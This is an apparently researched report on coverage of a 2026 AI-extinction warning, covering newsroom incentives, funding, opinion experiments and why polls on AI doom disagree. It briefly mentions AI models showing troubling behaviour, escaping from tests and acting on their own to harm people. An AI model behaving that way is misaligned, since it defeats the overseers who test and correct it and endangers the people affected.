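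Coxon's claim that executives were more frightened in private than in the press gave journalists another reason to pursue the story, since investigative reporters often look into gaps between what companies say publicly and what their leaders believe. Obsolete, whose author has a forthcoming book on AI, points out that the warning was not news to insiders. The press can therefore be accused of covering it late, since it treated as a revelation what people in the field had been saying openly for years.

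News organisations also have a commercial reason to frighten people. Weiss-Blatt reports that a Guardian article on the worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as its companion article on best-case scenarios. An essay calling for a slowdown in "the race to God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. Popularity doesn't make either article wrong, but it gives editors an incentive to run more like them whether or not the evidence has changed.

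### Reporting a probability that nobody can check

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade expresses how likely he thinks extinction is, and a reporter should present it as a judgement rather than a measurement. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record, because it should rain on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate this way, because extinction can happen only once.

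Waiting to see what happens does little to settle the matter. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 10% over ten years, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and both think it is spread evenly over the decade. The worried expert then gives five safe years a chance of about 95%, and the sceptic about 99.95%. If those five years do pass safely, a reader who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should favour the sceptic by only 51 to 49.

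Sharp calls such fears "vague and unfalsifiable" and looks at the same people's past predictions. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought that GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. That is a fair point against them. Sharp's other example is less convincing. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, so the prediction has not failed yet.

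Reporters can make these estimates more useful by stating exactly what is supposed to happen, by when, and under what conditions. They can also follow up on predictions with nearer deadlines. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents covered only the next six to twelve months, so starting in March 2027 reporters could ask him what evidence would show whether he was right.

Another good question is how the deaths would happen. Sharp points out that launching nuclear weapons usually takes several people, that banks keep backups disconnected from any network, and that biological weapons are hard to make. People who fear extinction often answer that a superintelligence would find a way that humans haven't thought of. It might, but they could give the same answer no matter what safeguard anyone described. This part of their case rests on reasoning about a system that doesn't exist yet.

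### Whom to quote

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. Journalists did this for years by pairing climate scientists with people who denied that humans were warming the planet. AI experts are divided about the risk of extinction, so quoting a sceptic beside a believer is usually fair. But a story that quotes only those two can leave out people like Newport, who expect serious damage but think extinction is far-fetched.

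Sharp complains that a host of the podcast Pod Save America took the warnings very seriously because they came from the people building AI. Sharp would treat those people as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Both approaches are too broad, because insiders know much more about some parts of the argument than others. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he has no special knowledge of how easily a disease would spread or whether a government would shut down a data centre in time. A reporter could ask a virologist about the disease and a former official about the data centre. Their answers would tell readers more than the opinion of a general sceptic who thinks the whole idea is silly.

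### Who pays for the coverage

Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes how people worried about AI supported reporting through Tarbell, an organisation that funds journalism about AI. Tarbell's backers have concerns ranging from disinformation to human extinction. Weiss-Blatt also wants reporters to say who funds the people they quote. She notes that the Future of Life Institute, which news stories often present as a small nonprofit, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

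Some of the money goes to social media creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship, ending with an event in Berkeley, that required 60% of participants' content to be about AI's effects on society, including lost jobs as well as catastrophe. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* described a month-long programme, partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that gave creators free housing if they posted a video every day, on almost any subject. Viewers would want to know about either arrangement, but the fellowship had more control over what they saw.

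The industry's allies have also tried to influence coverage. Tom's Hardware reported on Acutus, a news site that sent interview requests apparently written by AI, including one from a "Michael Chen" whom the recipient could not link to the publication. An investigator traced a connection between the site and OpenAI's political operation. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* makes the charge more strongly, but PauseAI campaigns against AI companies. The site seems to have had little influence, since X users had shared its articles only four times.

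Many publishers also do business with AI companies. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay for new Axios local newsrooms. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. All three publications were prominent in covering the September warnings. The deals didn't stop the Journal or Axios from running stories that embarrassed OpenAI, but readers can judge such stories better if each one discloses the relationship.

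Questioning who funds someone can also be a way to avoid their argument. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that David Sacks of the White House and Jason Kwon of OpenAI suggested some safety campaigners were serving themselves or billionaire backers. The campaigners called this an attempt to intimidate them. Reporters should disclose who paid for a claim and still check whether it is true.

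### Was the September coverage orchestrated?

Several writers argued that Coxon's warning was a planned campaign. In *The Birth of a Panic*, published on the conservative site PJ Media, Thorne (2026) calls it one of a series of manufactured panics, along with climate change and Covid. As evidence, she cites how quickly the story spread and the activists and legislation that were already in position. Speed is poor evidence of a plot, since posts often go viral without one. The activists and bills were there because people had been campaigning publicly on the subject for years.

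*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) offers more specific evidence about Coxon's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, writes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology" that had reportedly received money from the movement's funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation set up by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's main donors. Goertzel concedes that the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public, and that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

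If these details are right, Coxon may have been worried before he joined either company. Many readers would have assumed that he became frightened because of what he saw at work. If he was already worried, his fear is weaker evidence of what was happening inside the companies, and reporters should have asked him about this. But a scholarship four years earlier doesn't show that anyone organised his resignation.

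The most direct evidence concerns publicity. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said DEY, a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One source also said the firm had arranged interviews for Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If true, at least some of the coverage was planned, and Coxon misled people about the help he had.

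Whistleblowers often use professional publicists, which would explain how a little-known researcher got onto so many programmes so quickly, but not the whole response. Most of the post's early views came before the television interviews, and Pirate Wires offers no evidence that the firm arranged for Hubinger and other Anthropic employees to agree with him in public.

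## Does reading about extinction change what people think?

Reading about an AI catastrophe makes people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause one, at least for a few minutes. In the largest experiments, the shift was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and people kept worrying about more immediate harms such as lost jobs. An hour-long talk at Harvard apparently had a larger effect on people new to the subject. None of the researchers reported checking weeks later whether the change had lasted.

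### Why polls cannot settle it

If polls found that more Americans feared extinction in late September 2026 than in August, they could not show how much of the increase came from news stories. Coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation might be the reason, but in the same weeks OpenAI disclosed more troubling behaviour by its models, the president called the fear a hoax, and an election campaign was under way.

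Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't has a different flaw. Worried people are probably more likely to click on worrying stories, so those who follow the news would be more worried even if the stories had no effect. The same problem arises with experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The others may have become worried by learning the arguments, or they may have looked up the arguments because they were already worried. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* notes that Americans' distrust of AI science is consistent with the media's growing focus on its dangers, but leaves it to future studies to test whether one causes the other.

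In experiments, researchers avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts, then asking everyone the same questions. With enough people, the groups start out nearly alike in age, politics, earlier worries and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the reading must have caused the difference.

Few researchers have tested whether reading about extinction changes what people think about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers 251 studies of public attitudes. About one in eight used survey experiments, and the empirical work almost never dealt with AGI. Most framing experiments concern AI in general or particular uses of it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found more support for AI among people who read about social progress than among people who read a "Pandora's box" message, while pictures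 of menacing film robots made no difference. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,150 people in Germany positive or negative newspaper articles about factory robots, and the framing changed how they rated the robots' risks and benefits.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The best evidence on the effect of reading about extinction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

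Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with a short opening text under each, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants in the first experiment then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each of several outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up several things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

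The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
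| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, and at that threshold three or four would pass by luck even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted values correct for this by setting a stricter test. Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered the hypotheses, or recorded them beforehand, so they couldn't pick out the favorable results later.

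The effect is clearest in the first two rows. Reading just five headlines produced a modest rise of 0.28, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stayed where they were.

Only one result in the table supports the critics' fear that doomsday coverage makes readers care less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random, found a slight increase. Judging from the unadjusted p-value, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In the first experiment, catastrophic headlines made AI seem more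 capable of immediate harm, perhaps because any story about powerful AI makes it seem more capable in general.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the catastrophes literally, since human extinction would be far worse than job losses. Many may have treated the top of the scale as simply "very bad". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

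*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but treats the effect on funding, regulators' attention and the public agenda as an open question. This caution is justified, because participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas news space and legislators' time are limited.

The experiments also ensured that participants saw the headlines. Outside a survey, many would have scrolled past, and those who stopped might have read a rebuttal underneath. By 2024 most participants had probably already heard the idea that AI could end humanity, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, which may be smaller than the effect of the first ones.

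### Longer texts, and the words in them

Reading several pages about AI can change people's minds about more than its capabilities. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans on Prolific to read packets of articles and take a comprehension test after each one. They analysed 815 responses. The 97 people given a "Doomsday" packet read excerpts from three published articles, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

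After reading it, they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results on safety testing were about 37 times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it had not, and the results on AI's effect on society were over 147,000 times more probable. A small shift can have a very large Bayes factor, because the factor measures the evidence that a shift happened rather than its size.

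The results were inconclusive on whether people became more likely to believe that humans might lose control of AI. This belief is the closest to the extinction argument, so it might have been expected to change most. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions described less plausible dangers, they could have hidden a real rise. The same design makes the result on safety testing less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. The study also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with people who read something else.

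Hou and colleagues designed the study mainly to test a common complaint about AI journalism, that words such as "think" and "decide" mislead readers by making software sound human. The other 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, written with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference to nearly every opinion measured. An article's content seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, although small effects could still add up over years of reading.

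### Which arguments move people

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, informally surveyed the American public for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

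Even that small rise is uncertain, because many of the changes look like noise. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and participants found it more compelling than most of the real ones. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find their earlier number again.

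The argument from expert opinion did worst, though campaigners use it constantly. One reader of the survey plausibly suggested that some participants may have lowered their answers towards the experts' figure, since the text gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. If so, Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in September 2026 could have reassured some people who already gave a higher number, while alarming those who had never considered the possibility. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species did less well.

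In an early round of 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. The round was small, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments, but the reversal is striking. A news story that quotes a sceptic may leave some readers less worried than before.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds suggests a much larger effect. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot by an advocate of public outreach, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. The material was different, so the comparison with AI Impacts is rough. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and they lose nothing by giving it, so asking for a number before and after reading is a stricter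 test.

Advocates have reasons to doubt that extinction is the best place to start. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle with dangers that have no personal reference point. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children before moving on to AI models that escape from tests and to future catastrophes. Its findings come from focus groups, which record how people react while they listen, so they don't show what people believe afterwards.

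### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys from before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

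For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

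| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, probably because the arguments were new to them. The result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be chance. Newcomers and people already familiar with the subject had given similar estimates before the talk, and their estimates diverged only during the evening.

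The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate on arrival was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left almost no room for a rise. That share reached 96%, though the share who strongly agreed grew from 73% to 85%. People who would never attend such an event might react quite differently.

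There was also no control group. Little can have happened in the outside world during a one-hour event, but people who have just applauded a speaker may want to give the answer the speaker would like, even anonymously, and those who were unimpressed may have left without filling in the second survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these last two problems. They were also studying their own event. If more people had wanted seats than the hall could hold, the organisers could have drawn lots and sent the same survey to those who missed out.

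### Whether the effect lasts

All these researchers measured opinion within a single sitting or evening. A rise of a quarter of a point could fade within days as readers forget what they read, or last because they now notice other stories on the subject. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again after a few weeks, along with a control group that had seen the same news in the meantime.

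The coverage of September 2026 was unlike any of these experiments. People saw or heard the warning repeatedly for weeks, in headlines, on television and from friends, and the repetition may have had a larger effect than five headlines could. They also heard the president and other prominent people dismiss the warning. If the early AI Impacts round is any guide, those rebuttals could have cancelled much of the effect, or even reversed it for some people.

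## How many people think AI could end humanity, and why do polls disagree?

In September 2026, about three in four Americans said that AI posed at least some risk of destroying humanity, or that they were concerned it could threaten human survival. Three months earlier, about one in four voters called extinction from AI likely. In 2023, 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Opinion shifted somewhat over those three years, but most of the gap between 4% and 78% exists because pollsters asked different questions.

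### The main polls

YouGov asked Americans an early version of the question twice in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The think tank Rethink Priorities then ran a survey, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), to test whether the results would hold up under different wording. That June, it asked a new sample of Americans for a numerical probability (Rethink Priorities, 2023), and in 2024 it asked Britons an open-ended question.

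Four more polls date from 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a survey by the magazine The Argument. Politico published a poll by the London firm Public First on 16 September, eight days after Jacob Coxon's post, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports its main results. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) two days later, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

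In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's own words.

| Poll | People and dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | 20,810 US adults, early April 2023 | Concern "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 19% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, second poll | 1,000 US adult citizens, 7–11 April 2023 | Almost the same, for AI and eight other threats | 18% very, 28% somewhat concerned; 10% called it impossible |
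| Rethink Priorities (Elsey and Moss) | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years | At least moderately likely: 9% (10 years), 22% (50 years) |
| Same survey | Same people | Likeliest cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,407 US adults, 2–3 June 2023 | Percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 15%, average 26% |
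| Rethink Priorities | 1,452 British adults, 31 July–2 August 2024 | Three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years, in people's own words | 9% named AI |
| The Argument (Jain) | 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |
| Public First for Politico (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
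| CBS News | Americans, published 18 September 2026 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

Sampling error explains very little of this 70-point spread. Public First reports a margin of error of only 2.2 points.

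### One poll, four headlines

The Politico poll could support four accurate headlines, depending on which answers an editor adds together. Besides the three answers in the table, 15% of respondents said the risk was small and 7% said there was none, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That leaves about 15% who gave no answer.

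| Possible headline | Answers added together | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One in six Americans think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | Almost certain | 17% |
| More than a third see a significant risk or worse | The above, plus significant | 37% |
| Nearly two-thirds see at least a moderate risk | The above, plus moderate | 63% |
| Nearly four in five see some risk | The above, plus small | 78% |

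If 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, an editor who wanted to play down the alarm could also use the same result to report that 63% of Americans stopped short of calling it significant. That 63% includes the 15% who gave no answer. Leaving them out lowers the figure to 56%, or 48 of the remaining 85.

Journalists mostly chose the larger totals. The Express Tribune's headline about a majority is accurate, although its text rounds 63% up to "about two-thirds". Sputnik's headline, which says that most Americans consider the risk real, fits the 78%. Landymore (2026) goes well beyond the data in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, since people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

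The answer scale also mixes probability with importance. "Almost certain" describes how likely a risk is, while "significant" and "moderate" describe how much it matters, which depends on both its likelihood and its severity. Two people who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction might answer differently, one calling the risk significant because everyone would die and the other calling it small because it probably wouldn't happen. The percentages therefore can't be converted into an average p(doom) for the American public.

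More people saw a risk than wanted to pause AI development. In the same poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue for its benefits. Sputnik adds that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. The political divide was modest. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, even though Trump had called the fear a hoax that week. Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

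About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it. Another 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products, a view shared by critics who called the September warnings a sales pitch.

### Possible, likely or worrying

People can believe that AI could end humanity, not think it likely, and still be concerned, without contradiction. Pollsters have asked about possibility, likelihood and concern, and headline writers tend to blur them. The headline on The Argument's poll refers to voters who think AI "could" end humanity, but the poll counted those who thought it likely. Asking whether AI could do so would almost certainly have produced a much higher figure than 27%. The headline's "don't care" is also a stretch, since it refers to voters who did not rank AI among their top two issues.

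Concern is the hardest of the three to interpret. Elsey and Moss point out that people asked how concerned they are might be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. YouGov's second poll shows that concern doesn't depend only on likelihood. For AI the two results were close, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% at least somewhat concerned. But 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may expect such an end without dreading it, or see no point in worrying.

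Elsey and Moss tried to measure anxiety separately by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so the share who worried a lot about extinction must have been smaller. People can truthfully tell an interviewer they are "very concerned" and still rarely think about the matter.

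The highest figure for concern comes from the most cautiously worded question. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, so people could say yes even if they expected humanity to overcome the threat. YouGov asked whether people were concerned that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, also from September 2026, found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, both well below the 73% that Quinnipiac found among all adults. Wording probably accounts for much of that difference, but the pollsters also reached people in different ways, and some of YouGov's respondents may have answered before Coxon's warning spread.

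Quinnipiac's 73% covers fear of people misusing AI as well as fear of AI escaping control. When interviewers asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. Someone can be very concerned about human survival because terrorists might use AI to design a virus, yet be unmoved by the argument about misaligned superintelligence.

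The CBS News question doesn't mention extinction. An AI model that acted on its own and shut down a hospital's computers or drove a car into a crowd would be harming people. Most Americans worried about harm of this general kind, but that doesn't show how many expected everyone to die.

### AI alone or among other threats

The 4% figure doesn't show how many people took the idea seriously in 2023, because the question allowed only one answer. Elsey and Moss asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change came second, 8% chose a pandemic, and an asteroid impact also ranked above AI. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 25% from nuclear war and 20% from AI would be far more worried about AI than most researchers are, but would be counted only under nuclear war.

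People who rated each threat separately put AI nearer the middle. In YouGov's second poll, the share at least somewhat concerned was as follows.

| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
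| Alien invasion | 25% |

Both polls took place in the same month and ranked AI behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A campaigner could accurately quote the 46% and a sceptic the 4%. The 46% is the better guide to how many people were open to the idea, and the 4% to how many ranked AI first.

### With and without a prompt

Rethink Priorities asked British adults to type three things that might cause human extinction within a century, because a list of threats can suggest some that people had not considered. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, sorted the replies into categories, and people checked the results. After weighting, an estimated 58% of British adults named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI.

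In 2023, YouGov asked Britons a similar question but let them choose up to three causes from a list. About 17% picked robots or AI, nearly twice the share who named it unaided in Rethink Priorities' survey the following year. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's chose about two causes each. AI's share was therefore lower even though the extra answers gave every threat a better chance of a mention and climate change rose from 38% to 58%.

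Rethink Priorities offers two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI ending humanity until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, while seeing it on a pollster's list makes it seem respectable. Both effects would have been weaker after September 2026, when the evening news was discussing the subject.

Open questions elsewhere have produced similar results. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asked people for their top three causes of human extinction by 2100, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Differences of a few points between countries may reflect the samples more than real differences in opinion. The shares who mention AI unprompted in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States fall within a narrow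 range, well below the figures for Americans when pollsters ask about AI directly.

Unexpectedly, the British voters most likely to name AI tended to be supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party whose manifesto had not raised concerns about it. Rethink Priorities treats this result cautiously because people could give only three answers. Reform supporters seldom used one on climate change, which left more room for AI, so they may not have been more worried about AI than other voters were.

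### How soon

Many people who think AI might end humanity don't expect it soon. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. Both figures come from the same people and the same answer scale, so the longer period alone more than doubled the result. YouGov set no deadline and found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Its higher figure may come partly from the wording, since "somewhat likely" is probably an easier answer to give than "moderately likely".

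Coxon and Hubinger had warned of extinction within ten years or less, whereas the Politico poll of September 2026 concerned the risk of AI eventually destroying humanity. A respondent who saw the danger as coming only in the 23rd century could have answered "significant" without agreeing with Coxon or Hubinger.

### "Don't know", earlier questions and interviewers

The share of people without an opinion varies a lot between polls. About 15% of Politico's respondents gave no answer on the size of the risk, compared with about 2% on Quinnipiac's question about human survival. One reason may be that it is easier to click "don't know" on a screen than to keep telling an interviewer that you have no view. Quinnipiac's live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, although some people may answer a web survey by text message instead, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Participant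 Privacy Notice*.

How a poll treats undecided people can noticeably change its result. When YouGov asked Americans in 2026 whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were and 45% were not, which leaves about 14% undecided. Dropping the undecided would raise the concerned share to 48%, but that seven-point increase is far too small to explain why Quinnipiac got 73%.

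Earlier questions can also influence people's answers. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, respondents had just read about AI overtaking human intelligence, and about technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this would frighten people into saying they were concerned. YouGov's second poll dropped the question about AI's intelligence and put the one about a pause after the extinction questions. It began by asking about the end of humanity in general, added the eight other threats, and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible.

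The result was 46% both times. The simplest explanation is that the earlier questions made little difference. Two changes may also have cancelled out. For example, removing the talk of profound risks could have lowered concern, while opening with several questions about the end of humanity could have raised it. To tell these explanations apart, YouGov would have had to vary one thing at a time among randomly chosen groups.

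It did that for a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. A plain version got 57% support, one mentioning the technology leaders' fears got 61%, and one that also quoted their critics got 60%. Each group had only about 330 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Elsey and Moss found 51% support, but they offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose.

Elsey and Moss suggest that some people might hide a belief in extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, while others might exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. They therefore asked respondents to guess how many other Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, reasoning that people are franker about others' opinions than about their own. The typical guess was 13% and the average was 18%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. Elsey and Moss say they can't tell whether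 some respondents were hiding their fear or respondents were overestimating everyone else's.

### Who paid

The pattern in these polls is nearly the opposite of what sponsor bias would produce. The lowest figures, 4% and 9%, come from Rethink Priorities, which published its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers want people to take AI risk more seriously. Quinnipiac University, which funds its own polls, got 73% in a survey that its computing and business schools helped with. News organisations commissioned most of the others, and YouGov published its April 2023 polls itself.

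Sponsors have more influence over which questions are asked and which result goes into the headline. A news organisation has a reason to prefer a question that most people will answer with alarm, since "most Americans" makes a better story than "9% of Americans". Readers can allow for this by checking the full list of answers.

### From volunteers to a national estimate

Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed paid volunteers from Prolific in April 2023. It began with 2,523 Americans and kept 2,444 after removing those who did not consent, did not finish or failed attention checks. It then used a method called multilevel regression and poststratification, so its figures are estimates for the whole population rather than simple counts of respondents.

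Poststratification adjusts a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose graduates make up 75% of a sample but only 40% of the population. If 10% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates expect AI to end humanity, a simple count would give 15%. Poststratification would give 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%, or 22%.

Besides education, Rethink Priorities adjusted for characteristics including age, sex, race, income, party and state. These combine into many thousands of types of people, most of which are missing from any sample. The regression estimates how each characteristic is related to the answers, then uses those estimates to predict how, say, an older Republican woman without a degree in Ohio would probably answer, even if the sample includes nobody like her.

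The method can't correct for ways in which paid volunteers differ from other people of the same age, party and education. It also has no data on people who are never online, who made up about 7% of American adults in 2021. Rethink Priorities tried an alternative weighting of its June survey that accounted for how often people used the internet, and the results hardly changed.

### Opinions people had, and opinions they made up

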